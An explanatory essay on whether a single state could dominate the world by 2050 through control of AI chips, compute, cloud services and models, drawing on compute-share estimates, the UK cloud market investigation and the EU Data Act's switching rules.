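# Could one AI superpower dominate the world by 2050 through infrastructure and platforms?

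## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

In the artificial intelligence (AI) superpower scenario, one state could set terms for all the others by the middle of the century because their banks, hospitals, telephone networks and armed forces would run on its chips, data centres, software and AI models. The leading state would gain this position without invading anyone. It and its companies would sell services that other countries came to need, and that dependence would give the sellers power over what the buyers do. Writers on the subject usually name the United States as the leading state, with China as its rival or, less often, its replacement.

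In a February 2026 report for the Indian news agency ANI, which Lokmat Times ran as *Nation that wins AI race could lead global order till 2050* (2026), Nikhil Dedha argues that the United States leads in AI and could remain a superpower until 2050. Dedha reasons that a country that masters a breakthrough technology produces more, so it can spend more on defence, further research and influence in international institutions, which together let it write the rules that others live under. For this to happen, AI must first deliver the expected surge in productivity. In this version of the scenario, the United States dominates because it is richer and stronger than everyone else, even if no other country relies on American servers.

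The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt made a stronger claim in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* on 20 October 2026. In the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they write that the United States and China can make every country that wants advanced AI dependent on them, even without building alliances or using coercion. In their account, AI becomes an operating system that everyone else has to rely on. Governments deliver public services through models they cannot inspect. Companies build products on an interface, a connection that lets their software send requests to someone else's model, and the owner of that interface may raise the price or withdraw it overnight. The imperial centre, as they call it, can switch the supply of chips, minerals or models on and off at will.

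Their essay has two such centres, though, as does *The Two Empires of AI*, a shorter piece by the British politician Tom Tugendhat and the technology executive Christopher Ahlberg. The single-superpower scenario combines Dedha's lone winner with the mechanism from Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, and the combination requires more than either source does. While there are two suppliers, a country that Washington cuts off may turn to Beijing, or the other way round. One state can dictate to everybody only if that alternative disappears or becomes very unattractive.

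### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers needed to deliver AI: energy, chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. Each layer depends on the ones below it. Sources divide the stack differently, though the number of layers matters little. Jensen Huang's *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026) puts everything between the chip and the model into one layer called infrastructure, while *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts energy as part of infrastructure and gives data and security their own layers.

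Take a hospital in a country that makes neither advanced chips nor leading AI models. A patient arrives in the emergency department with chest pain, and a nurse types the symptoms into triage software, which ranks patients by urgency. The triage software is the application, and it is the only layer the nurse ever sees. To produce a ranking, it sends the nurse's notes to a model, a program that has learnt its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. The developer trained the model months earlier. Running it to answer the nurse's request is inference, and the hospital needs inference every few minutes, day and night, although it never needs to train anything. Both training and inference use compute, meaning computing power. (Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the word more widely, to take in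 the hardware, the software and the buildings as well.)

The hospital probably does not own the machines that do this work. Its software supplier rents them through a cloud service, which provides servers, storage and programs over the internet on demand. The biggest sellers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud data centres at global scale. The notes about the chest pain go to a data centre, a large collection of networked servers, which may be in another country. The servers contain graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that suit AI because they carry out many calculations at once. The GPUs run on electricity from a power station. Huang says that every successful application pulls on every layer beneath it, down to the power plant. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips, and has an interest in persuading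 governments that AI is basic infrastructure. He also expects every nation to build it, which is close to the opposite of the scenario.

The chip also depends on suppliers that make its memory, package its parts together, build the machines that print its circuits and refine the minerals that go into it. Economists call a supplier of inputs upstream and a buyer nearer the final user downstream. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that these positions matter because whoever controls an input that nobody else can supply effectively controls everything that requires it. Akimitsu adds that the danger is losing the input altogether, since a higher price does little harm. For example, if one component makes up 2 per cent of the cost of the triage service and its maker doubles the price, the service costs only 2 per cent more. But if the maker stops deliveries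 and no one else can supply the component, the service eventually ends, whatever the hospital is willing to pay.

How soon a cutoff takes effect depends on the layer. An installed GPU keeps working after its manufacturer stops shipping new ones, until it breaks or becomes too outdated to be useful. The provider of a rented server, or of a model accessed through an interface, can end access the same day.

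A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Developers of frontier models often keep the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, on servers they control, and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. If the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would no longer need a model company or a hyperscaler to keep providing service. It would still need chips and electricity, and it might get a worse ranking of its patients. The frontier premium is the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and cheap or open-weight alternatives. The larger it is, the more a country gives up by choosing independence.

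### What "dominance" can mean

In its oldest sense, domination means conquest. An army takes territory, and an occupying administration then taxes the people, polices them and replaces their laws. *Гегемония в кредит* (2026), the Russian translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article, defines empire more broadly, as a political body whose authority extends over large territories and peoples without their explicit consent. The Chinese translation gives the same definition. The article also holds that much imperial power never came from conquest. Applied to AI, "dominance" can mean a larger economy or the ability to deny services, conduct surveillance, or set rules and defaults, and a state could have any of these without the rest.

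Dedha's version is mainly about having the larger economy. A country that pulls ahead through AI does not take what others produce, as a conqueror does, and the others may also grow richer, only more slowly. The leading country can then outspend them on warships, research, or aid to friendly governments. This wealth buys influence, but it does not by itself enable the US government to compel other governments to obey.

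The ability to deny services is more direct. It belongs first to companies. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or the moderation of online content. Governments acquire the same ability through law, mainly through export controls, which require a licence to supply goods, software or services to a foreign person. Such laws also apply abroad, through a company's ownership or the technology it uses. For example, Tugendhat and Ahlberg expect the talent at DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, to come under American export controls in a crisis. Denial is cheaper and quicker than an occupation and puts no soldiers at risk, but it is a narrower power. An occupier can order the hospital to treat wounded troops, while a supplier can only threaten to switch off the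 triage software unless the health ministry gives way, and the ministry may choose to go back to paper forms instead.

Whoever hosts a service may also be able to see what passes through it, such as a nurse's notes, a bank's payments or the drafts of a diplomatic cable. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the advantage gained from seeing this traffic the panopticon effect, and the advantage gained from cutting others off the chokepoint effect. Both are forms of what they call weaponized interdependence, a state's use of its authority over the hubs of a shared network to coerce or watch others. People under occupation know that the occupier spies on them, through checkpoints and informers, but people whose records are held in a foreign data centre get no comparable sign. A state can watch the traffic only while it flows, so cutting a country off from its cloud services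 also ends the surveillance through them.

Setting rules and defaults is the least visible of the four powers. A default is whatever happens when nobody chooses otherwise. In the triage software, it could be the scale of urgency, the language in which the model performs best, the questions it declines to answer or how long the supplier keeps patients' notes. Spreading such choices is declared American policy. One aim of the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, is that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", and the order names continued technological dominance among its reasons. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), says the export packages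 run from hardware through models to applications for sectors that include health care, and must comply with export controls. A hospital that bought such a package would therefore receive American defaults, and its supply would have to stay within American law. Unlike an occupying power, which repeals statutes and issues decrees, defaults leave a country's parliament with every power it had before, including the power to overrule them, provided the supplier will adapt the product or another supplier exists.

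The comparison with empire is imperfect because countries consent to using foreign software. A health ministry can read the terms before it signs a software contract, while an occupied country has no such choice. But agreeing to buy a product at a set price does not mean agreeing to let a foreign government decide, ten years later, who may keep using it.

### A scenario, a forecast and three separate claims

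A scenario describes one way the future might unfold, without giving it a probability, in enough detail that people can think through what they would do. A forecast attaches a number and a date to an outcome so that people can later check whether it was right. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published both in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* in July 2026. Its staff describe alternative futures that they consider plausible, which can help officials and companies plan even if none of them happens. They also asked experts for forecasts of the world in 2035, scored from zero to one hundred on how concentrated the capability to produce frontier AI would be and how coherent its governance would be.

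Dedha's statement that the winner of the AI race "could" lead until 2050 is a scenario. It gives no odds, and 2050 is fifteen years later than the date the Council's experts had to consider. Turning the statement into a forecast requires breaking it into claims that can each be proved wrong separately.

One claim is that dependence will be deep. Using a foreign service is common and often harmless, but dependence is deep when losing the service would do serious damage and replacing it would take too long or cost too much. A hospital depends deeply on triage software if it no longer employs anyone who can rank patients without it, but not if it keeps the software as a convenience. Lock-in occurs when a customer's costs of changing supplier exceed the benefit. Many governments hope to avoid it through sovereign AI, but they don't all mean the same thing by that term. Segal describes AI sovereignty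 as an attempt by nations to control their own stack. Tugendhat and Ahlberg set a stricter test, under which a state must be able to design, train, operate, secure and deploy advanced systems without anyone else's permission. A country that only runs foreign models in its own data centres would fail this test. The question matters most for the middle powers, which are states with substantial resources other than the United States and China.

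The scenario also claims that the leading state can use this dependence as leverage. To do so, the state needs legal authority over the companies that provide the service, and it must be willing to accept their lost sales and its customers' anger. Its demand must also be one that the other government would rather meet than lose the service. Even deep dependence may provide no leverage if it is mutual, for instance if the customer refines a mineral that the supplier's chips require.

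The remaining claim is that the lead will last. According to Segal, the gap between leaders and followers could widen until the middle powers can never close it, if building advanced models continues to require huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI systems become able to improve themselves rapidly. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, in the text that Huxiu carries, say that a state below some minimum of energy, capital and compute cannot compete at all. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The scenario does not need a lead that large, but the lead must last until 2050, through many generations of chips and models.

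The scenario requires all three claims to be true, so it can be unlikely even if each claim is likely. Somebody who gave deep dependence a 70 per cent chance, usable leverage a 70 per cent chance if the dependence is deep, and a lasting lead a 70 per cent chance if both of those hold would have to put the whole scenario at about 34 per cent. The second and third estimates are conditional because the claims affect one another. Each time a state uses its leverage, it gives every other customer a reason to look for a different supplier. Successful pressure may therefore support the claim that the leverage is usable but weaken the claim that the lead will last.

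## Who controls chips, data centres, cloud services and models in 2026

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, own most of the machines that use them and sell most cloud services. American laboratories have built every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023. But factories in Taiwan make the best chips, South Korean companies supply most of their memory, and China has more electricity to spare and refines most of the minerals. Published figures for the American share run from nearly two-thirds to about three-quarters, but they measure different things. Some cover machines on American soil, some cover machines that American companies own, and others cover cloud services.

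### Chip design and fabrication

AI chips differ widely in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these calculations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method compares theoretical peak speeds, so it may overstate the usable computing power of a company such as Huawei, whose software is still maturing and may leave more of the hardware idle.

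In January 2026 the world had AI computing power equal to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). It drew over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses. The total covers chips designed by four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one Chinese company, Huawei. Nvidia's designs account for more than 60 per cent of the computing power. Google, the main exception to the reliance on Nvidia, holds around 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three-quarters of that to chips Google designed itself.

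Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each one is slower. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two gaps and expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute. Hardly any of Huawei's AI chips leave China, and Epoch AI's ownership estimates assign all of them to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Huawei had planned to sell more widely, but Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that it had shelved the plan. For now, a country that wants many advanced AI chips has to buy American-designed ones.

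Nvidia sends its chip designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The most important foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a denser and more efficient chip. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry. TSMC and South Korea's Samsung are already moving most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below. SMIC cannot easily follow because American-led controls keep the necessary machines out of China.

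The ratio of 11 to 1 overstates the gap in AI chips, because TSMC also makes processors for the world's phones and cars, while China uses its 7-nanometre lines almost entirely for Huawei phones and AI. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make the processors for about 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 if most of the processors were faulty and a quarter of the capacity went to AI, and that the number would pass 6 million if half of the processors worked and half of the capacity went to AI. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025, and its output is still growing.

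Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85 per cent of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest. Washington bans sales of this memory to China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, once Chinese production has grown. By then, Huawei's main constraint will have started to shift from memory to the slower speed of its chips.

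### Installed compute

Dedha's report for ANI gives the United States about 75 per cent of frontier compute. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Both figures can be right, because Epoch AI's estimate for April 2025, cited by Rhodium Group, gives the United States 75 per cent and China 15 per cent. The 90 per cent figure includes China's share, so quoting it as evidence of American dominance overstates the US share.

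The 75 per cent figure is a count by location. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) use the same research to say that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. The estimate is now about a year and a half old, and it depends on what companies and governments disclose, because Epoch AI compiled its list of over 500 AI supercomputers from public information. It also covers more than "frontier compute". Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Meta and Google, for instance, use much of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend posts.

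More recently, Epoch AI estimated AI compute by owner and put the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The full American share must be higher, because other American companies, such as SpaceX and the cloud firm CoreWeave, also own large numbers of chips. Epoch AI starts with what chip companies report earning and divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' figures and press reports. It leaves out chips smuggled into China, so its estimate of the Chinese share is too low by an unknown amount.

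The American advantage over China also varies with the source. The shares for April 2025 imply a ratio of 5 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about 9 to 1, and the technology writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly 7 to 1. Parrack and Wang were writing in October and November 2026, so some of the difference is probably due to the American lead growing after April 2025. By Rhodium Group's count, American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023 and ten times as much in 2025, and each year of such spending raises the ratio of installed machines. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a count of machines in China would miss.

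There is much less AI computing power outside these two countries. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

These shares could change quickly because total capacity is growing so fast. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The estimates are compatible because Emberson's period includes 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew at roughly sixfold a year.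 If You's slower rate continues, growth in the total will gradually slow towards it. Even at that rate, companies would install almost 16 times as much capacity in a year as they had three years earlier. Today's machines would soon be a small part of the total, so a lasting lead would depend on who can make and buy the next ones.

### Location, owner and law

A data centre in the Gulf may belong to an American company and run chips made in Taiwan, so how much of it counts as American depends on whether the measure is location, ownership or chip supply. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of AI compute. American companies own 700 units in the United States, and Chinese companies own 150 in China. In a Gulf state, a large American cloud provider owns a site with 100 units, and a local state fund owns another with 50. Both Gulf sites use Nvidia chips made by TSMC.

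| What is counted | United States | Gulf state | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the machines | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Nationality of the owner | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Law that binds the owner | 80% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

The last row adds up to 110 per cent because the hyperscaler has to obey two governments. The Gulf state can inspect its site, tax it or cut off its electricity. The US government can order the company to stop serving a customer there. In June 2024, for example, the US Treasury made American cloud companies drop all their Russian clients. Washington may also have legal power over the fund's site, if the licence for the Nvidia chips came with conditions on their use. That would bring American legal reach to 85 per cent, 15 points more than the count by location.

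Taiwan is credited with nothing in any row, although neither Gulf site could exist without its factories. Taiwan influences future deliveries, which a count of installed machines cannot measure.

The companies that use computing power may not own it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, and its ownership figures count those machines as belonging to the cloud companies. A foreign ministry that uses Anthropic's models could therefore lose service through an order to either Anthropic or Amazon, which rents computing power to Anthropic.

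For the single-superpower scenario, the most important measure is how much compute falls under each country's law, because a government can exert pressure only through companies that must obey it. The published shares count compute by location or ownership. The 75 per cent figure probably understates how much of the world's compute the American government could influence, because American hyperscalers often build abroad and American export controls still apply to chips after they leave the country.

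### The largest data centres

Training a large model is easier when the chips are in one place, so researchers also compare single sites. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX's Colossus 1 was the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle reached 300,000 in June 2025, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee is now the largest, with about 1.1 million.

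One of China's largest sites is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put it at about 7 per cent of Colossus 2. Huawei does not publish the figure, so they estimated it from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on the buildings, estimated how much heat those units could remove, and from that calculated that the computers inside could use up to 286 megawatts across four buildings. Three of the four appeared to be running, and one sign of this was the coloured smears that moving fans leave in the images.

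They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 76 per cent of the work of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100. Together, Horinger's chips were equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. So even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, Horinger could have anywhere from 3 to 12 per cent of its capacity.

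The gap will probably persist for some time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028, fewer than New Carlisle had in mid-2025. Still, comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. Colossus 2 is about 14 times the size of Horinger, while total American compute is an estimated five to nine times China's. China spreads its machines over more sites of modest size.

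### Cloud services and frontier models

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure services, according to Duffy's *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*. Unlike the 71 per cent of AI compute that five companies own, this figure covers ordinary storage and databases as well as AI, and it leaves out Meta, which owns many chips but has no cloud business. It is arguably the more useful figure for assessing dependence, because it counts services that others rely on. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta also account for more than 70 per cent of international undersea cable capacity, up from less than 10 per cent just over a decade ago.

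Chinese cloud companies have had almost no part in the global market for AI computing. Huawei reportedly tried to place small quantities of AI chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group writes that those efforts failed under the threat of an American backlash. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to have little capacity to compete abroad before 2030.

The American lead is much smaller in models. Rhodium Group compares them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. Every model that has raised the top score since 2023 is American, and Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months. Wang estimates the current gap at six to nine months. The United States released 45 notable models in 2025, China released 31, and every other country released fewer than ten.

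A lag of nine months means a government refusing American models could have something equivalent within a year. That may be soon enough for a hospital's triage software but much too late for defending a power grid against a new kind of cyberattack. Chinese developers say they would be closer if they had more chips. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models already used 800 billion parameters (also called weights) at a time, while Chinese developers were stuck in the tens of billions for lack of compute. If Liang is right, America's lead in models comes from its lead in chips, and it would weaken if China learned to make enough chips of its own.

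### The case for the United States and the case for China

The United States leads in the most expensive layers. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, its biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of American GDP, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Its advantages also reinforce one another. American laboratories earn far more than Chinese ones, Wang writes in Freedom Frequency, so they can pay for better researchers. Many of these researchers move from China, partly because they will have more chips to work with in America.

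Electricity is the weak point for the United States. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres in different countries and found that how quickly a site can start running matters more than the price of power. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. The United States and the United Arab Emirates now top their ranking because large projects move fastest there, but a year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

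China has no such shortage of electricity. It has recently added roughly 100 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity a year, and most of its coal plants run well under half the time. Rhodium Group calculates that by 2030 China could supply 280 gigawatts to data centres, more than double the projected American figure. Huawei's best system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work, so 280 gigawatts powering Huawei systems would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts powering Nvidia's. If China had enough chips, that would still be enough to match American computing power in 2030.

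China also leads in refining 19 of 20 strategic minerals. It made 40 per cent of the world's older types of chip in 2025, up from 32 per cent in 2023. These chips manage power and control motors in everything from cars to robots. Chinese companies make up an estimated 63 per cent of the supply chain for humanoid robots. If most of the value of AI ends up in machines that move and make things, these strengths may matter more than a lead of some months in models. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to high self-sufficiency across the whole stack. The United States has the stronger position today, but it relies on allies for much of it.

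In its verdicts, Rhodium Group counts those allies as part of the American side. Its "G7+" bloc consists of the G7 countries and the whole European Union, plus South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The right-hand column below applies a stricter test, whether any one country controls the layer.

| Layer | Rhodium Group's verdict | Does one country control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals, magnets and batteries | China dominant | China comes close, through refining |
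| Energy | China leads | No, countries can generate their own |
| Chips | G7+ dominant | No, though American companies lead in AI chip design |
| Cloud services | G7+ dominant | The United States comes close |
| Models | Parity | No, the United States leads and China follows |
| Network equipment and cables | G7+ slight edge | No |
| Phones, computers, drones and robots | China dominant | No, though China assembles the most |

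Rhodium Group judges China and the United States to be at parity in models, despite the American record of firsts. It also considers how widely people use the models, and Chinese open-weight models do well on that measure.

The production of advanced AI chips is the clearest example of a layer that no country controls. American companies design the chips, Taiwanese factories make them with Dutch and Japanese machines, and South Korean companies supply memory. Chinese refineries process many of the minerals used. Several of these countries' governments could interrupt production. The US government could cut a country off from American cloud services on its own, but it needs the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan to keep those services growing.

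## Why customers of a foreign cloud or AI provider find it hard to leave

Less than 1 per cent of British cloud customers change provider in a given year, according to *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. Low switching does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay, and customers praised the quality and innovation they were getting. But the CMA found that many of them thought the costs of moving or adding a second provider outweighed the benefits.

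### How dependence builds up

Suppose a national agency that issues driving licences moves its records to a large American cloud provider, probably because the service is cheap and covers everything the agency needs. Data centres and networks cost a great deal before the first customer arrives, so a provider with millions of customers has a lower average cost than a small rival. A domestic provider therefore tends to lose on both price and range of services, and then earns too little to catch up.

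The agency's programmers start building on the provider's services. If they only rent a plain server, they can leave fairly easily by copying their program to someone else's server. Leaving is much harder if they use a database or login system that only this provider offers, because they would have to rewrite their program, which sends its requests in that provider's format.

Cloud companies have usually charged egress fees for moving data out of their systems, so the agency's exit bill grows each year as its records accumulate, even if it buys nothing new. The CMA found that these fees most burden smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to what they spend. The agency's engineers also become experts in one provider's tools, and much of that knowledge is of little use elsewhere.

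Software that the agency bought years ago can also tie it to Microsoft's cloud. If the agency already runs Microsoft's Windows Server and its SQL Server database, it usually cannot take those licences to Amazon's or Google's cloud. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for its software than it charges some of its own cloud customers. Microsoft's cloud may therefore be the cheapest for the agency.

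AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software, are a newer obstacle to leaving. To process a licence application, an agent needs access to the records system, the payment system and staff email, and someone has to grant and check each permission. Over months it also builds up a working history, such as which documents the staff reject and how a supervisor wants refusals worded. Another company's agent would need all the permissions again and might make poor use of that history. So far this is an inference from how agents work. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played only a limited part in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected that part to grow.

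### The British cloud investigation

Ofcom, the communications regulator, studied the UK cloud market before the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did. The law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* describes how the CMA took up Ofcom's concerns in 2023 and investigated for two years. The investigation covered infrastructure services (processing, storage and networking) and platform services, which customers use to build and run applications. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020.

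Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market across the United Kingdom and European Economic Area combined in 2024. In platform services, Microsoft had 20 to 30 per cent and Amazon 10 to 20 per cent. Google came third in both, with 5 to 10 per cent. Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, which is hard to sustain if customers can easily switch. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority calculated that if prices were 5 per cent too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year, but it gave this figure as an illustration and did not estimate the actual overcharge.

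It also cleared some practices that critics had blamed. It found that discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount did not harm competition, because rivals could profitably match them. The free credits that large providers hand out were not harming competition either, for the time being.

The investigation imposed no remedies itself, but recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, a designation that lets the regulator write rules of conduct for a particular company. The board chose a softer course in March 2026. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out voluntary steps by both companies. Microsoft and Amazon waive egress fees for British customers who are switching, for at least 180 days, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. They charge no more than cost when customers move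 data between two clouds they use side by side, and they agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* notes that these commitments are not binding. The regulator cannot enforce them, but customers can enforce the fee terms, because both companies agreed to write those terms into British contracts.

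The board saw no material progress on software licences, and in May 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, proposes strategic market status for Microsoft in that field, and the CMA must decide by 13 February 2027. It also reviewed the cloud commitments on 16 October. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies had dropped the switching fees and made their first direct connections, to Google. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and move systems from one cloud to another, and it has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. Microsoft disputes the need for one. Its *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) calls the cloud market intensely competitive and notes that Google grew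 faster than Amazon or Microsoft in the last quarter of 2025.

Google's growth is a fair point about competition but has little bearing on dependence on the United States. A British agency that could move freely among Amazon, Microsoft and Google would probably pay less and cope better with a breakdown at one of them, but all three would still have to obey an order from the US government. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, leaves questions of technological sovereignty to the British government and reports the government's position that Britain cannot "own the AI stack".

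### What the EU Data Act requires

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers a legal right to switch providers. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *EU Data Act*, a customer can begin a move to another provider, or to its own machines, on no more than two months' notice. The old provider must then support the move within 30 days, or within seven months at most if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The right also covers contracts signed before the Act applied, regardless of any minimum term the customer had agreed to, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

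In the EU, a cloud provider may charge a departing customer only what the switch costs the provider until 12 January 2027, and from that date it may not charge for the switch at all. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, lists the costs that remain: ordinary service fees, charges for data that moves between two clouds used in parallel, and the customer's own migration work. Deloitte Legal notes that a contract may also include a proportionate penalty for leaving early.

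The Act deals with technical barriers as well as fees. Providers must remove obstacles that keep a customer from achieving "functional equivalence", a term quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman that roughly means getting comparable results from the features the old and new services share. Legislators evidently expected some services to remain hard to leave, because providers must also tell customers which ones are highly complex or costly to leave, or impossible to leave without significant interference with the customer's data or systems.

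The rules may still change, because a proposed package would amend the Data Act and other laws. The EU member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two must negotiate.

Even if the switching rules survive intact, they are better suited to customers who leave for commercial reasons than to those cut off for political ones. With full notice and the longest transition, a move takes about nine months, and the customer needs the old provider to keep running its systems during that time. If the American government ordered that provider to stop serving the customer, the right to switch would do little to keep those systems running until the move was complete.

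### A worked example

Abolishing egress fees may change little, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agency could save €200,000 a year on each system by moving it to a rival supplier. Moving a system costs €250,000 in migration work, including any egress fee, plus €100,000 in downtime and €50,000 in retraining. For a single system, the agency would spend €400,000 and break even after two years.

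Now suppose the agency has several systems that all exchange data with one another. The payment system looks up licence records, for instance, and the records system checks payments. If the agency leaves, engineers must rebuild the connection between each pair of systems, at €80,000 per connection. Five systems have 10 connections and 20 systems have 190, so the cost of leaving grows faster than the saving.

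| Systems | Yearly saving | Migration, downtime and retraining | Rebuilding connections | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.2 million | €0.4 million | none | 2.0 years |
| 5 | €1 million | €2 million | €0.8 million | 2.8 years |
| 10 | €2 million | €4 million | €3.6 million | 3.8 years |
| 20 | €4 million | €8 million | €15.2 million | 5.8 years |

Each extra system adds 0.2 years to the payback time. An agency with twenty systems and a five-year budget would stay with its provider, even though the rival is cheaper for every system. Leaving gradually would be no easier to start, because moving just one of the twenty systems would mean rebuilding 19 connections and would take 9.6 years to pay for itself.

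The break-even time depends heavily on how connected the systems are. If each system exchanged data with only four others, the agency would still break even after 2.8 years, no matter how many systems it had. Egress fees matter much less. If they made up €20,000 of each system's migration cost, abolishing them would bring the break-even forward by only about five weeks.

Coding agents could make more difference, because the CMA expects them to reduce the engineering effort of switching, at least somewhat. If they halved the cost of migrating systems and rebuilding connections, the agency with twenty systems would break even after 3.3 years. Cloud companies already offer such tools, though Microsoft's migration agent mainly moves customers from their own machines into its cloud. The CMA expects these tools to help customers switch between clouds later.

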